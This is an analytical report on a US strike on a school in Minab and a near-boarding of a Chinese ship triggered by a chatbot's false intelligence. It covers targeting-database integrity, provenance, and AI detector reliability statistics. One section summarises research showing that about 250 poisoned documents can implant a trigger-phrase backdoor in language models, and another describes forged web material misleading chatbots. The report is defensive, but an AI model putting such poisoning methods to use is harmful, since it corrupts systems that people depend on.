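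Nobody has reported whether Maven displayed the warnings that CNN's sources describe in MIDB and MARS. If it did, the staff had the alerts they expected and commanders overrode them, so trust in the software explains little about the strike. If Maven imported the records without the warnings, users would have seen an old entry with nothing to show its age. That would be a serious flaw in how the government and its contractor connected the systems, even if each part worked as specified. Palantir's claim that no evidence points to its software is hard to assess until the Pentagon publishes these details.

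Lawfare, a national security law publication, mainly blames the Pentagon's process for selecting targets, whether or not it uses AI. It argues that the military already has the tools to use AI responsibly but lacks the commitment to do so. The evidence from before the war supports blaming the process, because the record was wrong for years before anyone put it into Maven, and people, not software, had reviewed it. Maven became relevant in the last few days, when it let staff prepare target lists much faster and some of them thought it was also checking the data.

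### Would more time have helped?

The answer differs from one failure to the next.

| Failure | Did a control exist? | Would a few more days have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| The 2019 remark stayed in an unlinked tool | No automatic link; someone could have passed it on by hand | Little, since nobody acted on it for seven years |
| Later reviews left the record unchanged | Yes, the reviews themselves | Little, unless reviewers asked a new question |
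| Commanders approved records marked as old | Yes, warnings and a senior officer's approval | Yes, if analysts used the time to check flagged sites |
| Target vetting may not have taken place | Yes, but optional | Probably |
| Staff expected Maven to flag old intelligence | No reported function of this kind before the strike | Only if someone discovered the misunderstanding |
| No civilian-harm specialist saw the target | Yes, but not mandatory and very short of staff | Only with more staff and a decision to involve them |

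A few days would not have been enough to update the whole list properly. If the several thousand North Korean targets numbered 3,000 and the work took exactly a year, analysts updated about eight a day. At that rate, 1,000 Iranian targets would have taken four months.

Checking only whether each site still looked military would have been much quicker. If we assume that an analyst with a recent image needed 15 minutes per site, 1,000 sites would take 250 hours, or one ten-hour day for 25 people. The New York Times reports that the two intelligence agencies have dozens or even hundreds of analysts at the combatant commands, so staffing would not have ruled out this check. Some buildings look the same whether soldiers or civilians use them, but Minab would have been one of the easier cases, with a fence, a playground and children visible from above.

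The military argument for striking quickly was that an attack on the first day catches an enemy before it can disperse its forces, for example by moving boats out of a naval base. This argument is much weaker for a building whose record is ten years old. Commanders could have begun with the sites that analysts had verified and added others as they passed checks. The opening attack would have been smaller, perhaps much smaller if most of the old records had warnings. No public account gives the number of records with warnings, so nobody outside the Pentagon can estimate the military effect of this delay.

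### The Chinese embassy in Belgrade

The United States had made a similar mistake 27 years earlier without AI. On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American B-2 bomber dropped satellite-guided bombs on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. The planners had meant to hit the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency a few hundred metres away. George Tenet, then director of the CIA, explained the error to a House committee that July, but China rejected the American explanation.

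The CIA knew the arms agency's street address but not its exact position. An officer estimated the position from house numbers on nearby parallel streets and picked the wrong building, which was the Chinese embassy. China had moved its embassy there in 1996, and American officials had visited it several times, but the military and intelligence databases still listed the old address. Reviewers therefore found nothing wrong when they checked the target against those databases. One intelligence officer doubted that the planners had the right building and telephoned colleagues, but his doubts did not reach the senior officials who could have stopped the strike.

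The Minab planners knew the location but had the wrong description of it, whereas the Belgrade planners had the wrong location for a real military target. The cases are otherwise very similar. In both, people in the US government had the correct information but did not get it into the database, and the reviews that followed relied on the same faulty records. Tenet told Congress that database maintenance had suffered because the workforce was spread thin, and the same explanation could apply to the Defense Intelligence Agency's backlog in 2026.

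The Belgrade bombing is good evidence that a slower process without AI can make this kind of error. The campaign was in its seventh week, and the arms agency was the only target the CIA had proposed. Giving the same reviewers more time with the same databases might not have prevented the error.

Speed does increase how many such errors can get through at once. Suppose one record in 500 wrongly describes a civilian site as military. A list of 50 targets would contain such a record about one time in ten, while a list of 1,000 would contain two on average. If the force strikes the whole list in a day, it also has no chance to learn from the first mistake before making the second.

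### Changes since the strike

Palantir has since added tools to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target. They check for facts that would disqualify the target and for inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the tools have already caught some anomalies. Neither Palantir nor the Pentagon has published how many errors the tools miss or how often they raise a false alarm.

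These tools could have caught the Minab error only if they had access to the 2019 remark, recent images or public information such as the school's website. A tool that compared the MIDB entry only with other records derived from MIDB would have found no discrepancy. An officer would also have had to be willing to act on the result, since CNN's sources describe commanders who had warnings and went ahead.

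In June, the Pentagon announced an effort to use AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks, for similar checks. The Los Angeles Times gives the example of an agent that compares a target with public sites such as Google Maps and sends any mismatch to a person. Such sites would provide a source independent of the military's own databases, although public maps also contain errors and an enemy could alter them.

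The targeting doctrine revised in April now includes a section telling combatant commands to establish guidance on reducing civilian injuries and to consider criteria for positively identifying targets. A Joint Staff spokesperson called the section a "key update". The doctrine still makes target vetting optional and treats MIDB as the authoritative database. It also calls for everyone involved in targeting to share standardised data and stop relying on local databases, though it says no single system yet makes this possible.

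Central Command has also refilled a few of the civilian-harm posts it lost, according to Straight Arrow News. In October it hosted a symposium on reducing civilian harm, with technical experts and some foreign allies. These steps are small compared with the earlier cuts, and none of the public accounts describes a new rule that would stop a strike based on a record marked as out of date.

### The unpublished inquiry

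Admiral Cooper of Central Command ordered the inquiry in March and appointed an Air Force general from outside the command to lead it. The general submitted a report in April. The report then stayed at Central Command. A US official told CNN that it needed further work because the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps.

A second dispute concerns the detailed assessment that the Defense Intelligence Agency normally makes after an important strike, using all the available imagery and intelligence. The agency finished the two shorter stages that come first within a week, and their findings pointed to American responsibility. CNN's sources say that commanders had not ordered the detailed assessment by early July, which they called unprecedented for a noteworthy strike. The US official replied that the independent inquiry was meant to replace the assessment,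 because agencies with a role in the strike should not investigate it.

The need for independence is a good reason to keep those agencies from leading an inquiry, but it does not explain why other commanders could not see the early findings. According to Cohen, Central Command let only a handful of officers see what the people involved had said in interviews. US forces were still striking targets in Iran, and other commanders might have used the interviews to look for the same error elsewhere.

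In September a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. It concluded that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target, as the laws of war require. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* notes that the mission's report is not binding but could support later cases in international courts.

By mid-October the Pentagon had not released its own report, although officials had described it as all but complete for months. Advisers to Hegseth planned to hold it until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times. Officially, the investigation was continuing. A House defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the final report to the Armed Services Committee within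 30 days of completion, but the Pentagon could comply and still withhold the report for as long as it calls the investigation unfinished. The Senate's draft is also meant to compel the release of the Minab report and other civilian-harm investigations. House and Senate negotiators were still working on a joint text.

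## What would make targeting data trustworthy?

The record for the Minab school was out of date, and no public account suggests that anyone tampered with it. Stronger database security would not have corrected the error, because it protects entries from tampering whether or not they are accurate.

Data integrity therefore has to cover more than tampering. In the earlier example, a database still lists a food warehouse as an ammunition store. That entry is authentic if it comes from the analyst or agency named on it, and unaltered if nobody has since changed it without permission. It is current if it describes the building as it is now, consistent if it agrees with other records of the building, and complete if it includes every known fact that could change the decision. The entry may well be authentic and unaltered, but it is not current. Whether it is also inconsistent or incomplete depends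 on whether anyone in government recorded the building's change of use.

A certifier can test each property separately.

| Property | Control | Evidence to ask for | What the evidence cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authentic | A digital signature for each analyst or sensor | Results of attempts to insert records under a false name | That the analyst was right |
| Unaltered | Hashes, and a change log that nobody can edit | The share of trial alterations that the system detected | That the original entry was true |
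| Current | A date of last observation and an expiry date | The ages of all records, and a random sample compared with new images | What has happened since the last image |
| Consistent | Automatic comparison between databases | A list of unresolved conflicts and the age of each | That the databases did not copy the same error |
| Complete | Required fields, and a search of every tool that holds remarks | The share of planted test remarks that reached the right record | Facts that nobody has collected |

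Computers can check a record for forgery and alteration in a fraction of a second, so a force has little reason to skip these checks when time is short. Checking whether the record is current takes longer, because someone must have looked at the site recently.

### Hashes and digital signatures

A hash is a short fingerprint of a file. When the analyst finishes the warehouse entry, software runs it through a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a string of fixed length. SHA-256, standardised by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), produces 64 characters. Changing one digit of the coordinates produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to create two different files with the same hash. When a planner opens the entry a year later, software computes the hash again and compares it with the stored hash. If the two differ, the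 entry has changed.

An intruder who can edit the entry and the stored hash can defeat this check by replacing both. Digital signatures prevent that. The analyst has two mathematically linked keys, a private one that only she holds and a public one that anyone may have. Her software uses the private key to turn the hash into a signature. The planner's software uses the public key to check that the signature was made with her private key and matches the entry. Without the private key, the intruder cannot make a valid signature for the altered entry. The system also needs an office that certifies who owns each key and cancels lost or stolen keys.

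None of this makes the entry true. If the analyst relied on an old picture, wrote "ammunition store" and signed, the signature will pass every check for as long as the key is valid, because it proves only that the holder of the key approved those words.

Dates can mislead in the same way, since a record signed this morning may rest on an observation from 2019. Staff reviewed the Minab site several times without correcting its label, and under a signing system each review could have added a new, valid signature to the wrong label. Records should therefore show separately when someone last observed the site and when someone last approved the text, so that a planner who sees "observed 2019, approved 2026" knows to ask whether the site has changed since 2019.

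### Provenance and the Chinese ship

Provenance is the record of where a piece of data came from and what people and software have done to it since. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, 2026) describes a case where provenance appears to have been missing. In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military. It claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme.

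*AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, Ynetnews' summary of CNN's account, reports that the military was preparing to intercept the ship, with armed personnel getting ready to board and aircraft already in the air, when officials examined the report more closely. They found that a chatbot had misidentified the cargo, and they called off the operation.

The error began with intelligence that Special Operations Command Pacific in Hawaii provided about the ship's cargo manifest. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about it. The chatbot combined this with open sources and classified signals intelligence and reached the false conclusion. The analyst then used AI again to put the finding into the standard format of an intelligence report, and sent it out. Ynetnews notes that decision-makers are used to trusting documents in this format.

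A digital signature would not have stopped this report, because a real analyst had written and sent it. Its readers apparently didn't know that a chatbot had supplied the central claim. Provenance attached to that claim would have recorded the manifest, the chatbot and its version, the question the analyst asked, and any check the analyst made afterwards. An officer could then have consulted the manifest directly. Controls on stored data alone would not have been enough, because the manifest itself may have been accurate. Provenance also needs to cover the conclusions that software draws from the data.

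The story rests on CNN's anonymous sources. Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship* (2026) and the other accounts attribute it to CNN without adding a witness or document. According to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), an AFP report, CNN had four sources, and Central Command did not immediately respond to a request for comment. Special Operations Command Pacific and the Pentagon did not respond to CNN either. The account is plausible and fairly detailed but officially unconfirmed.

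CNN did not establish what the ship was carrying, and AFP notes that CNN did not specify a destination. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Data Is the Target* nevertheless describes the supposed nuclear components as bound for Iran. Readers may also confuse the incident with a real seizure a few months earlier. The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Intercepts Ship Carrying Chinese Missile Components to Iran* (2025) reports that a US special operations team stopped a ship off Sri Lanka and confiscated Chinese-made parts that can make missiles more precise. That seizure may have made the later claim easier to believe, although no account makes this connection.

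It is also unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one, though the difference may be small. Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* reports that a former senior official told CNN the internal tools are "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick". It also cites experts who say the government has no single standard for verifying what such tools produce. According to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, CNN's sources said similar errors had happened before but gave no number.

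### Who may change a target record?

In the 1970s Kenneth Biba of MITRE, a US research organisation, developed a model for the US Air Force to protect data integrity. It gives every person, program and file a grade of trustworthiness. Its strict form has two main rules: nobody may write to a file of a higher grade than their own, and nobody may rely on a file of a lower grade.

For targeting, the authoritative database could have the highest grade, reviewed intelligence reports a middle grade, and web pages and unchecked AI output the lowest. A chatbot then could not edit the warehouse entry. Biba also described a looser version, the low-water mark, in which a person or program may read lower-grade material but then drops to that grade. Under this rule, the report on the Chinese ship would have had the same grade as the chatbot's answer, however official it looked, until someone had checked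 the cargo against the manifest.

A strict rule against relying on low-grade sources would have kept the information on the Minab school's public website from the people who needed it. A targeting system has to take in doubtful material without automatically treating it as true.

David Clark and David Wilson's 1987 model handles this better. They based it on commercial bookkeeping, where a clerk cannot type a new balance directly into the ledger. Important data may change only through approved procedures, each person may run only certain procedures on certain data, and no one may complete a sensitive change alone. Every change is logged. Separate periodic checks confirm that the data still satisfy basic rules, as an accountant checks that the books balance. A procedure either converts outside material into valid data or rejects it.

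Suppose an imagery analyst notices food lorries at the warehouse. She doesn't have permission to overwrite the words "ammunition store", but she can propose a change of use by submitting a dated image, her reason and the site's reference number. The analyst responsible for that country has to answer within a fixed time. If he agrees, a third person from another office compares the new description with the image and approves it. The software then signs the new version and keeps the old one in the log. Each night, a separate program checks for records without an observation date and for sites on both the target list and the no-strike list.

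The procedure for outside material matters most for a case like Minab. An analyst's 2019 remark had no such route into the authoritative database, so nobody had to accept or reject it. Under the Clark–Wilson rules, it would have stayed on a list of open items until someone did. That decision could still have been wrong, but it would have had a name and a reason attached.

Requiring three people for every change would slow down urgent corrections. A force can avoid this by letting any analyst, acting alone, mark a record as doubtful, while still requiring a second person to remove the mark or to label a site as military. A false military label can get civilians killed, which is worse than the delay or missed target that may result from wrongly marking a record as doubtful.

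### How quickly records go out of date

Nobody has published the rate at which sites in a database change use, so this example assumes 1 percent a year. Without checks, 99 percent of the records are still right after one year, and about 98 percent (0.99 × 0.99) after two. After seven years, 93.2 percent (0.99⁷) are right and about 68 in 1,000 are wrong.

If a share *r* of sites changes each year, the share of wrong records after *t* years is 1 − (1 − *r*)^*t*. The formula treats all sites as equally likely to change and ignores the few that change back.

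| Sites that change use each year | Wrong per 1,000 after 1 year | After 3 years | After 7 years | After 10 years |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.5 percent | 5 | 15 | 34 | 49 |
| 1 percent | 10 | 30 | 68 | 96 |
| 3 percent | 30 | 87 | 192 | 263 |

Most of these errors would not endanger civilians. An ammunition store that becomes a barracks is still a military site. If one change in ten turned a military site into a civilian one, seven of the 68 wrong records would describe civilian places as military. But even a strike list of 20 sites would have about a three in four chance of containing at least one wrong record, if the records were seven years old and the annual rate of change was 1 percent.

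The same arithmetic can set an expiry date for each record. If a commander accepts that up to 2 percent of records may be wrong, and 1 percent of sites change each year, someone has to check each site every two years. For a type of site where 5 percent change each year, the limit is just under five months. The record of a low building at the edge of a growing town should therefore expire sooner than that of an underground missile base. A force could estimate these rates by comparing a few hundred old records of each type with new images.

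This work can be manageable in peacetime. A database of 10,000 sites with a two-year limit between checks needs 5,000 checks a year. At 15 minutes each, the time assumed earlier for a quick look at a site like Minab, they would take 1,250 hours, less than one analyst's working year. Thorough updates take far longer, as the year-long effort on North Korean targets showed. A quick look only identifies sites that need a thorough update, and it misses a change in who uses a building if the roof looks the same.

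An expiry date on a record is useful only if something happens when it passes. Before the war with Iran, commanders set aside alerts about old records, according to CNN's sources. The certifier should therefore ask how many expired records went onto strike lists, who allowed each one and what that person checked first.

### Comparing databases and public maps

Reconciliation means comparing two databases and resolving the differences. The software first has to recognise when two entries describe the same place. US intelligence agencies give installations reference numbers for this purpose, but a number can become ambiguous when a site is divided. The Minab school and the naval base began as one compound, so someone reading a remark filed under the base's number might not have been able to tell which building it concerned. Comparing outlines on a map is safer because it shows when a new fence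 or entrance divides an old site.

The software then compares the descriptions and lists every conflict, such as "ammunition store" in one database and "food warehouse" in another. A person has to check where each description came from. The software should not choose the newer entry by default, since someone may have copied old information into it.

Agreement between databases is useful only if their information came from separate sources. If two databases each describe 68 sites in 1,000 wrongly and their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong about the same site in roughly five cases. If one was copied from the other, both will be wrong about all 68, and comparing them would reveal none of the errors. Reviewers had the same problem before the Belgrade embassy bombing. With provenance records, a certifier can count the separate observations behind the entries.

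Software can also compare targets with public maps, as the AI agents that the Pentagon announced in June are meant to do. The software looks for schools, clinics, shops and other civilian places inside or beside a target's outline and sends any match to an analyst.

Suppose the software checks 1,000 sites against maps, and seven of them have become civilian. It flags five of the seven but also raises 50 false alarms, perhaps because a shop stands next to a real base or a map entry is in the wrong place. At 15 minutes each, analysts can examine all 55 alerts in under 14 hours of work and save five civilian sites. The software misses the other two, so a site without an alert still needs a recent image. These figures are illustrative, and the Pentagon has published no such results for its agents.

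If a map entry alone could cancel a strike, an enemy could easily protect a missile depot by labelling it as a school on a public map. If the entry only sends the case to an analyst with a recent image, the enemy gains a short delay. Labelling a school as a depot would be far more dangerous. A force can guard against this by never treating a public map as evidence that a place is military.

### Deliberate corruption

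Enemies can also corrupt the data a model learns from, the scene in front of a sensor, or the public material that analysts and chatbots use. Homeland Security News Wire points out that a system becomes more useful as it takes in more sources, but also exposes more.

#### Training data

Data poisoning means deliberately corrupting the data that an AI system learns from or uses to answer questions. Researchers long assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of a model's training data. That would make large models hard to poison, because even 0.1 percent of their data is an enormous amount of text.

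Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained 72 language models from scratch. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns). They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text to teach each model to produce gibberish when a certain phrase appeared and to behave normally otherwise.

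The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up only 0.00016 percent of the largest models' training data. The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a finished model to a task. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the number of poisoned examples the attack needed.

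So few documents are very hard to find by sampling. If the average training document has 1,000 tokens, the largest models were trained on about 260 million documents. A random sample of 10,000 would have about a 1 percent chance of including any of the 250. Sampling detects ageing records much more easily. At the assumed rate of change, a sample of 300 seven-year-old site records would contain about 20 wrong ones.

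The result applies only partly to targeting. It concerns language models, not the vision models that detect vehicles, and leading commercial models may be much larger than the ones in the study. Producing gibberish is also a simple behaviour, and the experiment does not show how many documents it would take to make a model misjudge one type of site while doing everything else correctly. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the effect survives the safety training that commercial models receive, and further training on clean text slowly weakened a related attack. They do not claim to have shown a complete attack on a real product.

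A certifier should therefore reject the argument that a huge training set dilutes bad data, but should not treat 250 as a danger threshold for military systems. The supplier should have to show where the training data came from and who could change it. *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (Articles of War, 2025), by a US Army lawyer who favours using poisoning against other countries, concedes that the United States is particularly vulnerable because it relies on open-source, commercial and foreign-derived datasets.

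The legal scholar Samuel White argues in Articles of War's *Poisoned Wells Before The War* (2026) that states poison data mainly in peacetime, and that the effects can be difficult or impossible to remove once a model has trained on that data. A force that waits until a war starts to check its training data may therefore have no clean model to go back to. Keeping dated copies of datasets and earlier models would let engineers retrain or replace a suspect model.

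#### Deceptive scenes

Decoys and camouflage nets deceive without interfering with the data system. A satellite image can be genuine, unaltered and only minutes old, yet show an object that is not what it appears to be. The inflatable tank in the first Scarlet Dragon exercise was a practice target, so the strike on it went as planned. In a war, striking a decoy like that would waste a missile.

The usual control against decoys is a second sensor that works differently. An inflatable tank may look right from above but give off little engine heat and leave no tracks. A certifier should ask for tests with decoys, and for the share that fooled both sensors at once. A good result covers only the decoys in the test, so the force needs to repeat the tests as it finds new decoys in the field.

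#### Forged public material

AI has made false photographs and documents easy to produce. These can reach a targeting system through a chatbot that searches the web, without anyone poisoning the model's training data. In *Data Poisoning Primer*, a memorandum for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, Hershkovitz (2026) cites the Pravda network, a Russian-linked operation that placed manipulated content in open sources, including some language editions of Wikipedia.

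Hershkovitz points out that human checks may fail because analysts and AI systems consult many of the same public sources and so may both reason from the same false material. An analyst who checks a chatbot's claim with a web search may find the page that misled the chatbot and take it as confirmation. The analyst should look for the earliest copy of the material and for evidence the enemy could not have planted, such as an image from the force's own satellite. This shows whether the claim has independent support, but not who made any forgery.

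Software for detecting poisoned data is still weak, according to Hershkovitz. Screening tools have trouble catching false samples that look valid, and audits of finished models are expensive and can miss small distortions. The memorandum recommends several layers of defence and advises organisations to assume that some poisoning will occur. This advice seems right for targeting, but officers who know that some data are false, without knowing which, may also hesitate over good intelligence. Lieutenant General Mary O'Brien, then the US Air Force's cyber policy chief, warned that an adversary who injected uncertainty into AI-supported decisions would leave the force "kind of dead in the water", Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. Clear provenance limits that damage because staff can set aside records from a doubtful source and keep using the rest.

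### What official guidance asks for

In May 2025 the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI published *AI Data Security* with partner agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It is for government bodies and defence contractors, among others, and covers three risks: data from suppliers, malicious changes to data, and data drift. Drift is a change over time in the data a model receives, such as when a new camera produces pictures unlike those the model learned from.

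The agencies recommend many of the controls described above. They advise organisations to track provenance in a signed log that allows additions but no edits, use hashes to check data in storage and in transit, sign approved revisions, limit access and repeat their risk assessments. They also advise buyers to consider asking suppliers of datasets and models for a formal certification that their products are free of known compromised data. Because the certification covers only known compromised data, a supplier can honestly sign it without having looked very hard.

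NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) gives engineers a common vocabulary for attacks. It distinguishes poisoning, which targets a model during training, from evasion, which manipulates a trained model's inputs. It also describes defences and their limitations. A certifier can use it to check whether a supplier has tested against each type of attack or only the easiest one.

This guidance is advisory, and it focuses more on AI systems than on whether each record they use is correct. Checks for drift look for broad changes across many inputs, so they would not detect that one warehouse had changed hands or that one school now stood behind a new fence. An armed force could follow all the advice on hashes, signatures and access and still have both records wrong. It would have to set the missing requirements itself, such as a maximum age for records of each type of site, a deadline for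 answering an analyst's remark, and a minimum share of planted test remarks that must reach the right record.

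## How can an AI component be shown to be reliable enough?

Even with good data, a detector can mistake a timber lorry for a missile launcher. Before relying on it, a commander needs to know its reliability, which is the probability that it does its job under stated conditions for a stated number of uses. Most published figures for military AI omit the conditions, and some also leave the job unclear.

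### What the accuracy figures measured

The best-known figures for Maven date from 2024 and come from Bloomberg. According to York (2024) in the Kyiv Independent, soldiers correctly identified a tank 84 percent of the time, compared with about 60 percent for Maven and 30 percent for Maven in snow. Air Force Times describes the figures as Pentagon data about objects in general, and puts Maven below 30 percent in bad weather or poor visibility. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting* says the figures come from tests and that the humans were analysts working with the 18th Airborne Corps.

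None of these accounts gives the number of pictures. Chance alone could move a score of 60 percent by about ten points either way with 100 pictures, or by about three with 1,000. It is also unclear whether the analysts and the software were tested on the same pictures.

A claim that a detector "correctly identifies" tanks could refer to its recall, the share of real tanks it finds, or its precision, the share of its alerts that are right. If there are 100 tanks along a front and the detector raises 120 alerts, 60 of which mark real tanks, its recall is 60 percent and its precision is 50 percent. Low recall means that tanks escape, while low precision wastes analysts' time and, if nobody catches the errors, leads to strikes on the wrong targets.

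Reports of Maven's first months may differ for this reason. *Operationalizing Project Maven*, in Trajectory Magazine, repeats a Defense One report that the first algorithm identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80 percent accuracy a week after combat trials began. In *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a Lawfare review of Katrina Manson's book, Kraus (2026) writes that early detections were wrong more than half the time. The two may describe different trials, since Trajectory Magazine places the first deployment in the Middle East and Kraus in Somalia. But both figures could fit the same software. If it marked 80 of 100 real people and vehicles, and also marked 100 bushes and shadows, its recall would be 80 percent and 56 percent of its detections would be wrong.

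The Pentagon has not published a newer accuracy figure for Maven. CSIS writes that by all accounts the platform has improved dramatically since the exercises of 2023 and 2024, but gives no figure. A more recent commercial benchmark, Roboflow's *Object Detection Benchmark* (2026), gives the best general-purpose AI models a score of about 85 percent in October 2026. Roboflow sells computer-vision tools. Its measure, mAP@50, combines precision and recall across types of object. As Ultralytics' *YOLO Performance Metrics* explains, a detection counts if the area shared by the model's box and the correct box is at least half the total area the two boxes cover. These scores are not comparable with Maven's 60 percent, because the pictures, the models and the measure all differ, but the 2024 figure is too old to describe current software.

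The figures of 60 and 84 percent also don't show that analysts would do better without the software. *Point, click, destroy* (2026), another review of Manson's book, describes a drone strike that US forces were about to launch when an analyst noticed a shepherd walking into view. The analyst had taken 40 seconds to see him. When the team ran Maven on the same video, it detected the shepherd in less than a second. One replay does not establish a rate, but it suggests a better experiment than comparing people with software. Testers could give the software to one group of analysts, withhold it from another, and compare the errors of both groups on the same video.

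### Why half of a good detector's alerts can be wrong

Suppose a detector finds 95 percent of launchers and wrongly flags 1 percent of all other vehicles. If it scans 10,000 vehicles, of which 100 are launchers, it flags 95 launchers and 99 other vehicles. About 49 percent of its 194 alerts are therefore correct.

The detector's precision depends heavily on the base rate, the share of vehicles that are launchers. If *b* is the base rate, *s* the share of launchers that the detector finds and *f* the share of other vehicles that it wrongly flags, its precision is *sb* / (*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

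| Launchers among the vehicles | Correct alerts per 10,000 vehicles | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 in 10 | 950 | 90 | 91 percent |
| 1 in 100 | 95 | 99 | 49 percent |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9.5 | 100 | 9 percent |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.95 | 100 | 1 percent |

The detector is equally good in every row. On a test set in which half the vehicles were launchers, its precision would be 99 percent. A supplier could truthfully advertise that figure even though most of the detector's alerts would be wrong on an ordinary road.

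According to *Point, click, destroy*, Maven was still making ten incorrect detections per square kilometre long after its deployment in Ukraine. At that rate, it would make 1,000 false detections in an area ten kilometres by ten. If the area contained 50 Russian vehicles and Maven found them all, fewer than 5 percent of its alerts would be correct.

A low error rate also produces many errors when software searches a very large collection. Wood and colleagues describe Clearview AI, a facial recognition company that offered its services to Ukraine and claims to hold two billion pictures of faces from Russian social media. If such software wrongly matched one face in a million, a single search of those pictures would return 2,000 wrong matches. Maven's output has reached a similar scale. Hvylya's *130 Sites, 1 Billion Detections* reports that the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency had stored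 a billion AI detections by mid-2025. If 1 percent of them were wrong, the store would contain ten million errors.

One remedy is to narrow the search to places where launchers are more common. If intercepted radio signals point to one valley, and one vehicle in ten there is a launcher, the same detector has a precision of 91 percent. Raising the score required for an alert also reduces false alarms, but the detector then misses more launchers.

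One argument for accepting weaker algorithms at sea relies on the base rate of hostile ships. Officials have suggested to Manson that, in a possible war in the western Pacific, almost everything still in a declared area would be hostile once commercial ships had had time to leave, so an algorithm that cannot tell one ship from another might be good enough (Bateman and Manson, 2026, *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*). The argument is sound if the area is empty of civilians and the attacker knows where its own ships are. The algorithm would not protect a fishing boat that missed the warning.

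### How many trials does a claim need?

Testers often want to claim that a component's failure rate is below a given limit. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, the chance of 3,000 trials without a failure is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. A tester who sees no failures in 3,000 trials can therefore claim with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. Statisticians call the general form of this result the rule of three, because the 95 percent upper limit on the failure rate after *n* trials without a failure is roughly 3/*n*.

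Failures don't necessarily rule out the claim, but they raise the number of trials it needs.

| Failures in the test | Trials to claim below 1 in 100 | Below 1 in 1,000 | Below 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 300 | 3,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 470 | 4,700 | 47,000 |
| 2 | 630 | 6,300 | 63,000 |

The tester has to fix the number of trials in advance, because someone who keeps testing until they get a run without errors will eventually get one even from a poor detector.

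The more often a force uses a component, the stricter the reliability claim should be. If software had checked each of the 13,000 targets that US forces struck in Iran and failed once in 1,000 checks, it would have failed 13 times. To expect no more than one failure, the force would need a failure rate of 1 in 13,000, and about 39,000 trials without a failure to support that claim.

The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. Tech Policy Press reports that Maven's first algorithms assessed each frame of video separately, so the boxes marking objects flickered on and off. At 30 frames a second, 100 seconds of video contains 3,000 frames, but if they all show the same lorry from the same angle, they count as little more than one trial. A certifier should ask how many different vehicles, places and days a test covered.

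The trials must also represent the conditions of use. A detector meant to work in desert and forest, in summer and winter, and by day and night must be tested in eight combinations of conditions. Proving a rate of 1 in 1,000 in each would take 24,000 clean trials in total. For some targets, even a few hundred good pictures are hard to get. *Point, click, destroy* reports that when Maven's engineers tried to build an algorithm for finding submarines, they discovered that the hard drives on the US Navy's P-8 patrol aircraft were wiped after every mission.

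Choosing the best of many models by their test scores can also make them look more accurate than they are. The Maven team reduced more than 1,500 algorithms to about two dozen for Ukraine in 2021 and 2022. Suppose all 1,500 had a true accuracy of 60 percent and the team tested each on 200 pictures. If the algorithms' errors were unrelated, the best two dozen would have averaged about 69 percent on the test through luck alone, but only 60 percent on new pictures. The final score should therefore come from pictures not used to choose the model.

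### Why testing cannot prove very low failure rates

Civil aviation regulators want failures that would destroy an airliner to occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA examined whether tests could establish such a rate. A billion hours is about 114,000 years. Running 1,000 copies of the software at once would cut this to 114 years, but showing the rate with 95% confidence would take about three times as long without a failure (the rule of three), or more than 340 years.

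Butler and Finelli also rejected inferring a very low failure rate by multiplying the rates of separately written programs. Two programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours would fail together only once in ten billion hours if their failures were independent, but proving independence takes as much testing as proving the very low rate directly. In an earlier experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 versions of one program written separately and ran a million tests on each. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

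Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion by another route in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). They argued that a tester who starts with no strong opinion and sees software run for a long time without failing should give it only about an even chance of running for the same time again. By the same reasoning, software that has passed 3,000 trials without a failure has about a 50 percent chance of getting through the next 3,000 without one, and only a 19 percent chance of getting through the next 13,000. Someone who wants more confidence needs other evidence, such as a mathematical proof or long experience with similar software, but Littlewood and Strigini doubted that such evidence could close a gap as wide as the one between what testing can show and what aviation requires.

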